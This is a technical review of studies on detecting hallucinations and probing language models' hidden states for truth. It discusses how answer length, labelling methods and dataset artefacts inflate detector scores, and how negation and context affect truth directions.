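Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that use uncertainty on trivia and other short factual questions. With the second set of labels, the detectors missed 50% of the confabulations on average, 36% of the semantic illusions and 31% of the expressed uncertainty. The average for confabulations is unreliable because results varied widely between detectors and few errors were left in that category. Uncertainty signals from hidden states and attention caught confabulations best, and those from the model's wording caught them worst.

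Kim and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector gives a high score to an answer that expresses uncertainty, because they do not regard such answers as hallucinations. Flagging them is correct for an error detector, since the answers are wrong. But a user hardly needs a detector when the model has already said it is unsure. Including many such cases in a test makes a detector look better than it is at finding the errors that users would otherwise miss.

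Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sort errors by cause and suggest a kind of detector for each:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Suitable detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model favours no answer strongly | Uncertainty measures, probes |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a false answer | Comparison with an outside source |
| Distraction | The model has the fact, but part of the question points it to another answer | Removing key words to see how its preference changes |
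| Unstable reasoning | Different attempts take different routes | Uncertainty measures, probes |

In one of their examples of distraction, the model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, perhaps because it links him more strongly with the record label.

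Tong and colleagues tested detectors on similar questions about scientists, including a subset for which they had checked that the model knew the relevant facts. These are AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Detector | Scientists, facts known | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.708 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.671 | 0.840 |
| Removing key words | 0.910 | 0.949 |

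When the model knew the facts, semantic entropy was close to chance and the hidden-state classifier was somewhat better. Tong and colleagues labelled 57% of the errors in that subset as caused by distraction. The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy because, unlike the other two methods, it does not learn from labelled answers.

Wrong knowledge, where a model has learned a false answer as fact, should be the hardest case for a probe. Even a probe that perfectly measured what the model represents as true would classify the answer as true. Tong and colleagues put 48% of the TriviaQA errors in this class, yet Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.840 on it. The classifier may have detected some uncertainty that repeated sampling did not reveal. But the score is pooled across questions, so question difficulty may account for some of it.

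## How much of the score comes from answer length, labels and the choice of dataset?

A high score can come from how researchers built the test, as well as from difficulty, familiarity or confidence. Researchers choose which answers to include and how to label them, and either choice can make the label correlate with something as trivial as the number of words in the answer.

### Labels that punish long answers

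Many researchers label answers automatically by how many words they share with a reference answer. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, ignoring any words in between. If this sequence has m words, the answer has n and the reference has r, then

ROUGE-L = 2m ÷ (n + r).

A common rule labels an answer wrong if its word-overlap score against the reference is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this rule fails. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a correct twelve-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference was just "1813", so the answer scored 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15, and was labeled wrong. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every answer of six words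 or more, even if it contains the reference.

The grading method can change a large share of the labels. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions from Google searches, with no example answers in its prompt. Grading by word overlap marked 7.8% of its answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini, which judged their meaning, marked 39.0% correct. Counting the words in each answer predicted the overlap labels with an AUROC of 0.934, higher than any other detector in the comparison, but predicted GPT-4o-mini's labels with an AUROC of only 0.634.

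The table shows AUROCs averaged over three sets of factual questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across sampled answers.

| Detector | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
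| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With overlap labels, answer length is the best detector for both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is clearly better than length, while EigenScore is only slightly better for Mistral. Perplexity's score fell most on Mistral's answers to the Google questions, from 0.852 with overlap labels to 0.584 with the judge's. This is a drop of 31% from the original score, but *The Illusion of Progress* reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

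The judge's labels are probably more accurate than those from word overlap. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. The judge's agreement score with the human labels was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for word overlap. This sample exaggerates how often word overlap is wrong on ordinary answers, but when the two methods disagreed, people usually sided with the judge.

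### Length under better labels

Length still predicts errors when a judge assigns the labels, because wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* also tested prompts with five example answers, which encourage short replies. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, between semantic entropy at 0.732 and EigenScore at 0.694. For Llama, variation in length across the samples scored 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.747 for EigenScore. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely be a computationally intensive way of measuring length.

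Length can be a meaningful cue, though. If a model's sampled answers vary a lot in length, they probably also differ in content, so variation in length partly reflects the model's uncertainty. A word count could also get part of its score by detecting refusals, which the study counted as hallucinations. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a name or a date. With example answers in its prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Google questions and 924 of the 4,150 in another set. *OpenHalDet* also uses GPT-4o-mini as its judge but leaves refusals out, so the same detector could score differently in the two studies even on identical answers.

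### Two detectors that do not depend on length

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) predicts errors from the first meaningful token of an answer. They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, compute the entropy, divide it by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means a single token has all the probability. Across two sets of factual questions and three models, this score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that sampled ten more answers and checked how many agreed in meaning.

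Longer answers had lower scores, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. But wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, which would produce such a correlation even if the score did not depend on length. Gabriel and Wang therefore computed partial correlations, which compare correct answers only with other correct answers and wrong answers only with other wrong ones. If the score were measuring length, it would still fall within each group as answers got longer.

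On the PopQA questions, the partial correlations were between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, they were −0.05 for Qwen, −0.17 for Mistral and −0.18 for Llama. Even a correlation of −0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the score, so length explains at most a small part of it.

Another way to control for length is to compare only outputs of similar length. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, did this for an agent that calls software tools, for example to book a flight. Their detector is a small set of added weights that processes the same text as the model and then lists any values it classifies as made up, such as a travel date the user never gave. A value is labeled as made up if the user neither stated nor implied it, so a guess counts as an error even if it turns out to be right.

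For Qwen3-4B, the detector's overall AUROC was 0.966. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh divided the tool calls into four equal groups by length. Longer calls were faulty more often, with 45% faulty in the shortest group and 70% in the longest. But the detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 within every group, so length can't explain its performance. It scored 0.865 on the longest tenth of the calls, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 calls.

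Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a separate language model to judge the text alone, and it scored between 0.894 and 0.968 in the same four groups. Much of the signal is therefore in the text of the conversation, so ruling out length does not show that the detector needs the original model's hidden states.

### Answers that give themselves away

Labels can be perfectly accurate and still be predictable from superficial features of the answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for such features in TruthfulQA, a popular test built around common misconceptions. They used a version with 790 questions, each paired with one true and one false answer. Their classifier never saw the questions and used only six features of each answer:

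- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression on these features, which works like a linear probe with six inputs, distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.715. The two negation features mattered most. Without them, the AUROC fell to 0.592, whereas removing the word count lowered it by only 0.005. This makes sense for a test about misconceptions, because the true answer to a question that assumes a myth often begins with "No" or "Nothing". A detector that relied on negation would do well on this dataset but be useless for ordinary questions.

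This version of TruthfulQA fixes a flaw in an earlier multiple-choice version, which let models guess the answer by comparing the options. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which announced the new version, reports that models scored about the same on both, and takes this as a sign that they had not been exploiting the flaw much. This is better evidence about models that simply answer the questions than about probes, because training a probe on the dataset rewards any feature that separates the labels.

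The six features separate true from false answers much better on some other datasets. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, and the features reach an AUROC of 0.973. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, they reach 0.821, and word count alone reaches 0.710. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they reach only 0.509.

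Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the leak in TruthfulQA. To score each pair, they multiplied the difference between its two answers on each feature by the classifier's weight for that feature, then added up the results. They counted only differences in the same direction as the average difference over the whole dataset. They removed the highest-scoring pair, refitted the classifier and repeated this until the AUROC was no higher than 0.53, then put back any pairs that did not push it above that limit. On the remaining 476 pairs, the six features had an AUROC of 0.528.

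That result is low partly by design, because the procedure stops when the same six features stop working. Other clues may remain. Namjoo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model trained only on the answer options picked the true one 83% of the time without seeing the question. Some of the model's success may be legitimate, because many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements that a knowledgeable reader could judge without the question.

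### Reversing the clues

To see whether classifiers use these clues, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new questions about misconceptions, with answers that reversed the usual pattern. The false answers were longer and hedged, and they opened with a negation, while the true ones were short positive statements. They also wrote 131 ordinary factual questions without controlling the style of the answers.

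They encoded texts with nine existing models and trained a logistic regression on each model's output, much like a linear probe. They trained each classifier once on all of TruthfulQA and once on the 476 cleaned pairs. The table shows how often some of these classifiers preferred the true answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | Reversed clues, full training set | Reversed clues, cleaned set | Ordinary questions, full training set | Ordinary questions, cleaned set |
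|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 45% | 63% | 61% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 43% | 63% | 64% | 62% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 63% | 66% | 63% |
| Six features only | 0% | 0% | 60% | 68% |

The Llama classifier did far worse than guessing when the surface clues were reversed, so it must have learned to follow them or something closely related. Training on the cleaned pairs clearly helped five of the nine classifiers, but the Llama classifier still scored below 50%. All nine also did fairly poorly on the ordinary questions, where the best result with either training set was 68%, so what they learned from TruthfulQA did not transfer very well.

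### Prewritten errors and a model's own

HaluEval and TruthfulQA supply wrong answers, so a model being tested can read them instead of generating its own. Azaria and Mitchell also supplied false sentences, which they made by swapping values in a table. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) argues that such synthetic data lacks realism, which limits what it can show about text that a model generates itself. The paper's remedies include a way to choose more plausible false statements from tables.

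Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, trained a probe on how the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B change between several of its upper layers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers and 0.62 when the model answered freely.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of the drop to the way HaluEval was built, and the difference in answer length that Namjoo and colleagues measured supports this. But a model's own errors may also be harder to detect because the model tends to write wrong answers that it finds plausible, whereas an answer written by something else may contradict what the model has learned. A probe could detect that contradiction without using any superficial clue and still do worse on the model's own mistakes.

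The same probe scored 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as a collection of freely generated answers without this problem. But Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 examples come from HaluEval, with the same labels, and their six features scored 0.971 on those examples. The probe's 0.91 is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond the style of the answers.

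On RAGTruth, where human experts checked answers that models had generated from retrieved documents, the probe scored 0.47 and a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.46, both no better than guessing. The labels record whether the documents support the answer, so the task differs from recalling facts. Probes can detect a model's own errors better than this, since Orgad and colleagues' trivia probes reached 0.85 on answers the model had written.

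### A single direction

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked what a successful probe on prewritten answers is using. They had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters read true and false answers from TruthfulQA and from two dialogue datasets. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they took the difference between the two class averages as a direction:

δ = average for false answers − average for true answers.

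The direction δ is the mean shift, and projecting a hidden state onto it gives a single number that can serve as a detector. Lee and colleagues also tried the opposite, removing the part of every hidden state that lies along δ and training a new classifier on the rest. These are average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean shift alone | 0.834 |
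| The mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| The whole hidden state | 0.928 |
| The whole hidden state, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| The hidden state without the mean shift | 0.499 |

A single direction thus gives most of the performance, and no performance remains without it. Lee and colleagues conclude that simple probes are enough for this kind of data. None of the 12 more complex designs they tried did better than a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

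The other directions raise the score from 0.834 to 0.952 even though they are useless without δ. This can happen if the number along δ is the sum of a useful signal and some noise, and another direction contains only the noise. The second direction would contain no information about truth, but subtracting it from the first would make the signal clearer.

The score of 0.499 follows almost automatically from the method, so it is not strong evidence that δ is special. Removing δ gives true and false answers the same average hidden state, so any linear classifier's weighted sum has the same average for both classes. Logistic regression does best on such data by setting every weight to zero, which gives every answer the same predicted probability. This is exact for the training data and approximately true for new data from the same source.

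Removing the difference between the two groups' averages would also leave a linear classifier with nothing to use if the labels were long and short, polite and rude, or any other pair. The experiment therefore shows where the information that separates the labels lies, but not whether that information concerns truth, negation or something else that differs between the groups.

### Is the direction about truth?

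Lee and colleagues give several reasons to think that δ is not a superficial artefact. Length does not explain the result. In their tests, word counts alone scored at most 0.610, and removing the effect of length changed the probes' AUROCs by no more than 0.003. But Namjoo and colleagues' results suggest that negation matters much more than length on TruthfulQA, so length is the wrong thing to check there.

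Two of the other reasons are weaker. Probes trained on random labels scored 0.5, but this does not rule out a surface clue, and neither does Azaria and Mitchell's similar check. The pattern was the same in all three models, but all three were given the same texts, so any clue in the texts would be available in each model.

The best argument for δ comes from steering. Shifting the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B towards the "false" side made its multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA less truthful, and removing the direction made them more truthful, so the direction affects what the model does. But the direction also came from TruthfulQA, so a shift in the model's preference for negated answers might have a similar effect.

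A small pilot experiment by Lee and colleagues is more informative. They used 817 answers that a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote to TruthfulQA questions, 370 of which were wrong. A probe on the prewritten answers scored 0.943, but the mean shift from those answers scored only 0.477 on the model's own. The mean shift computed from the model's own answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction. So whatever δ measures in the prewritten answers, it doesn't identify this model's own errors. Lee and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusions to prewritten answers.

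### From one dataset to another

Orgad and colleagues found that their detectors did not generalise well across datasets. This may be because the mean shift points in a very different direction in each dataset. Lee and colleagues compared the directions from their three datasets using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was about 0.12, which is larger than the 0.013 expected from random directions in a space this size but still corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees.

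Retraining the probes on 500 examples from the new dataset helped only partly. On Mistral, their average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination with its own direction. To test this, they split TruthfulQA into halves containing different question categories. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85, about seven times the figure for directions from different datasets. They take this as evidence that the directions reflect types of hallucination rather than quirks of the datasets.

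The test can't clearly separate these explanations. Both halves come from TruthfulQA, so they share its misconceptions and its style, including any excess of negations in the true answers. A probe that measured only style would have a similar direction in both halves and a different one in the dialogue datasets. A better test would compare two independently built datasets that contain the same type of error.

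A detector can also seem to generalise because its training and test datasets were built in similar ways. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's experiments, most probes scored near or below 0.5 when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. The highest score, 0.725, came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. That result is easy to explain if most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval.

A failure to transfer does not prove that a detector was using an artefact, because hidden states can contain a general signal that a simple probe fails to isolate. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh provide some evidence for this. An ordinary linear probe on Qwen3-4B scored 0.782 on tool calls like those in its training data, but only 0.616 on unfamiliar tools and scenarios. A linear probe trained on the hidden states as modified by their detector's added weights scored 0.944 on familiar calls and 0.915 on unfamiliar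 ones.

The result did not hold for Llama-xLAM-2-8B, where the full detector's score fell from 0.926 to 0.649. The score of the language model that judged only the text fell by about as much, from 0.903 to 0.630, whereas for Qwen the same kind of judge fell only from 0.915 to 0.884. Whether a detector transfers therefore seems to depend partly on which model produced the outputs, not only on whether the detector reads hidden states.

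Differences in prompts, labels and sampling make it hard to compare transfer results between papers. *OpenHalDet* standardises these across 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use, and reports full tests on four models. Even under the same conditions, a detector's performance depended on both the task and the model. Detectors with access to a model's internals had the highest potential scores, but this access did not reliably improve detection.

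## Do probes trained on true and false statements follow truth or plausibility?

Simple statements avoid many of the problems in the earlier sections. Researchers can pair "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" with a false version of the same form, "The city of Tokyo is in Poland", and have a model read both. Both statements name the same city, and neither comes with a question, so a probe cannot use question difficulty to tell the true statement from the false one. The main remaining alternative is that the probe detects plausibility rather than truth, because a model also gives "Japan" a higher probability than "Poland" after "Tokyo is in".

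### Matched statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false statement about each, so a detector that measured only how familiar a city is would score exactly 0.5 on this set. They chose the countries for the false statements at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, a country with many large cities, such as China, would have appeared mostly in true statements, and a probe could have learned to treat its name as a sign of truth.

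Other sets contained right and wrong translations of Spanish words, or comparisons of two numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Marks and Tegmark also made negated versions of the city and Spanish statements by adding "not". They chose facts that their models, three sizes of LLaMA-2, were very likely to have learned.

To decide which hidden states to probe, they had a model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. Replacing states at the end of the statement, including the one at the full stop, moved the model's answer strongly towards "TRUE". The model computes those states after processing the whole statement and before answering, so they could hold a judgement about it. The probes use the state at the full stop.

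### Telling truth from probability

The negated statements separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the statement false. The table shows how truth correlated with the log probability that this model gave each statement.

| Statements | A true example | Correlation of truth with probability |
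|---|---|---|
| Cities | Paris is in France | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | Paris is not in Japan | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | "Carne" means "meat" | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | "Nariz" does not mean "giraffe" | −0.89 |

A probe that measured only text probability would do well on the ordinary statements and worse than chance on the negated ones. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on ordinary and negated city statements together, accuracy on the other sets rose, mainly because the probes did better on negated Spanish statements. Text probability can't explain that improvement, because the false statements in that set tend to be more probable than the true ones.

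They also trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text. The "likely" training set contained 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide, but worse than chance on sets where the two conflict. A direction that separates probable from improbable text therefore does not reliably separate true statements from false ones.

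These controls rule out text probability as the whole explanation, but the probes could still be following what Marks and Tegmark call "close association". A model might detect that Paris and France are associated and reverse the result when the sentence contains "not". For sentences this simple, though, that is nearly the same as determining whether they are true.

Number comparisons help separate truth from plausibility, because no two numbers are associated the way Paris and France are. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons using "larger" and "smaller" classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must use something fairly general. But that could be probability, which has a correlation of 0.95 with truth on the Spanish statements.

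A steering experiment has the same weakness. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B judge Spanish statements while they shifted its hidden states along the direction between the averages for false and true city statements, both ordinary and negated. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently as true ones, this shift scored 0.85, and a shift along the direction from the "likely" set scored 0.70. The truth direction clearly affects the model's judgements, but so does a direction learned from text with no facts in it.

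### Why "not" can break a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, showed that a probe can fail badly without such controls. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA-30b, trained them on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six classifiers did worse than chance.

A result below chance suggests that the classifiers had learned something that reverses when "not" appears. Four versions of one statement show how this can happen:

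| Statement | True? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

Truth and matching always agree in the top two rows, so training on such statements cannot favour one over the other. They always disagree in the bottom two. A probe that detected matching would therefore get every ordinary statement right and every negated one wrong.

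Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the ordinary versions of the scientific facts they tested on. The classifiers still did poorly on the negated versions of those facts.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" to give the two statements scores that add up to 1 and lie far apart. Their probes met this goal but were only 50% to 57% accurate. A probe can meet it by tracking truth or any other property that only one statement in each pair has.

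### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure geometrically. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions in the hidden states, which we can call G and P. Roughly,

hidden state ≈ topic average + t·G + t·p·P,

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction, because a statement's position along it depends only on t. Position along P depends on the product t·p. In the table above, this product is +1 in exactly the rows where the city and country match, so P behaves like a direction for matching.

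For ordinary statements p is always +1, so true and false ones differ along G + P, and a probe trained on them will learn something close to that sum. Negated statements differ along G − P. How well the probe transfers therefore depends on

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

If G is longer than P, the probe also works on negated statements. If P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the lengths are equal, it can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones.

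Training on both kinds of statement lets researchers isolate G. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built this way was 94% accurate on simple statements and also transferred to lies that a model told in longer scenarios. Bürger acknowledges that G might still be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every possible change in the text.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two directions, P and G, at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the results fit the formula well. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on ordinary city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, P and G each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, G accounted for more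 than P, and the probes transferred well.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for ordinary and negated statements start out opposite, become perpendicular, and then align. The model seems to represent whether the city and country match before it represents whether the statement is true. A probe can therefore track association at one layer and something closer to truth at another, even when it scores nearly perfectly on ordinary statements at both layers.

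### Does it depend on the model?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. They attribute the probes' failures on negated statements mostly to the model.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
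| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The pattern is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, or anything better than chance, as a success. They also used only one layer per model. For the 8B models it was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so some of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later. Layer choice can't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers and their classifiers still failed. They used an older model and messier statements, which may explain the difference.

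Bao and colleagues also trained probes on statements about animals using the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore depended on something the model had learned, rather than learning the facts from the labels. However, a model learns which words go together as well as which statements are true, so the probes could have relied on either.

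### From sums to cities

Some of the best evidence for a general truth signal comes from a probe trained on arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues trained it on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", with wrong results off by at most ten. They tested it on three sets of statements about cities: ordinary statements, negated statements, and pairs of statements joined by "and". At layer 25, its AUROC averaged 0.96 across the three sets.

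No single set can score above 1.0, so an average of 0.96 means the negated set scored at least 0.86. The probe's training data included no sentences about cities and none containing "not". A probe that tracked text probability, or whether the city matched the country, would have ranked most of the negated statements the wrong way round. The simplest explanation is that the probe tracks truth or something close to it.

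Probes separate true from false statements less well when checking a statement takes several steps. One of the harder sets contained statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.82 on it, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

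Poulis and colleagues conclude that task difficulty limits truth directions, but they did not check whether the models could judge these statements correctly when asked. If a model has not determined that a sum is wrong by the full stop, no probe can find that judgment there. The harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute to the result.

### Rewording the statements

Misspelling a word in a true statement doesn't make it false. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether true and false statements stay separable in the hidden states after changes like this. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so a lower score means the hidden states themselves separate the statements less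 well.

Perplexity measured how improbable each version was under a model. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96, and the probes' scores fell as perplexity rose. The same happened with three sets of question-and-answer pairs and in most of the ten models tested. On exam questions that the model answered correctly, the decline was about as steep as on the full set, so it was not confined to facts the model lacked.

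Haller and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text. But part of the decline may occur simply because a typo in a name can hide which person or place the statement is about. Translation also fits their account poorly, because it lowered the scores more than the other changes did but barely raised perplexity.

Negation did not hurt probe performance in this study, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probe, not the hidden states. But a new probe trained only on negated statements could measure whether the city and country match and reverse the result. Its success shows that true and false statements are separable, which we would expect whether the hidden states encode truth or only the association between city and country.

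The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost separability faster than any other. This fits poorly with the view that truth directions become more general with scale, but the evidence for that view is transfer between topics and across negation. A large model might have a truth signal that covers many subjects but works only when the sentence is in a familiar form.

### Changing what comes before

Whether a statement is true can depend on the sentences before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) used descriptions of pictures that the model wasn't given. A description might be "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the statement "The children are wet". Without a description, a linear probe on Llama2-7b gave the statements an average score of 0.50. The next table shows the average scores when a description came first, for probes trained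 with and without descriptions.

| What comes before the statement | Probe trained without descriptions | Probe trained with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A supporting description, presented as correct | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| The same description, presented as incorrect | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| A contradicting description, presented as correct | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The scores move in the right direction when the description is presented as correct. But they stayed high when a supporting description was called incorrect, which should have removed the reason to believe the statement. Mentioning children in water apparently made "wet" fit whether the description was called correct or incorrect, so the scores seem to follow association more than truth.

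Irrelevant text also moved the scores. For the probe trained without descriptions, an unrelated description shifted the score about 1.1 times as much as the relevant one, and a string of random characters shifted it about as much. Training with descriptions reduced these ratios to 0.72 and 0.57. Much of the problem therefore comes from how the probe is trained, but a large effect remained.

Llama2-13b seems to use a sentence's position along the probe's direction when it processes later sentences. On science questions, Schouten and colleagues shifted the hidden states of supporting sentences towards "false", and the probe's score for the statement that followed fell by up to about ten percentage points.

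Even a neutral instruction can change the direction that best separates true from false statements. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple city statements, the best direction was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statements. The probe trained on single sums still transferred better when the question was included, averaging an AUROC of 1.0 on the three city sets. Asking for a judgement may lead the model to compute one more uniformly. Prompts that favour false answers, such as personas, are a harder case, but they matter mostly for lie detectors.

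### Statements about places that don't exist

Every statement so far was either true or false, and the model usually had the information to judge it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model can't have learned anything that supports or contradicts these statements, so they were labelled "neither". The study tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

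A calibration step let several existing probes, including the one from Bürger and colleagues, abstain. Each probe could return "true", "false", both labels or none, and an answer of both or none counted as "neither". The probes still often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false.

This is a serious weakness in a detector meant to catch errors, since a model can produce a fluent sentence about a subject that was absent from its training data. It is less surprising given how probes work. A linear probe divides the whole space of hidden states into two sides, and the probe's training doesn't determine where an unfamiliar kind of statement will fall. The calibration step used only ordinary true and false statements, so its guarantee doesn't extend to invented ones.

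Probes trained on all three labels (true, false and neither) did much better, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third signal besides true and false. That signal could be familiarity with the names, because the "neither" statements contain made-up names, and Brzezinka's probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly even with no statement to judge.

They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites, because the direction for "true" was not the reverse of the direction for "false". Their design alone could produce this result, because the classifier for true statements and the classifier for false statements each separated their own class from all other statements, including the invented ones.

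Suppose hidden states have just two coordinates, truth and unfamiliarity. True statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3). The direction to the true statements from the midpoint of the other two averages is then (1.5, −1.5), and the corresponding direction to the false statements is (−1.5, −1.5). These two directions are at right angles, even though truth and falsehood are opposites on the first coordinate. The finding is therefore compatible with a single truth direction and a separate familiarity direction.

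### Falsehoods that a model finds plausible

Another way to test plausibility is to make the false statements as probable as the true ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* did this with Azaria and Mitchell's tables. For each true statement, the researchers substituted every other value from the table and kept only the false versions whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true statement's. They dropped facts whose true version was not among the model's most probable tenth of candidates, since the model might not know them.

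In the resulting data, false statements were often more probable than true ones. The best classifier for Llama 2-7b averaged 77% accuracy on topics it had not seen in training, ranging from 93% on cities to 63% on animals. The best average on the original statements was 83%. For OPT-6.7b, the best accuracy fell from about 71% to 65%. Plausibility may have helped with the original statements, but most of the accuracy for Llama 2-7b remained without it.

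*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* then tested statements that the models wrote themselves. Each model answered trivia questions ten times, and the researchers kept the questions that it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. This design holds question difficulty nearly constant, because every question supplies about as many right answers as wrong ones. Classifiers trained on these answers were only 56% to 59% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

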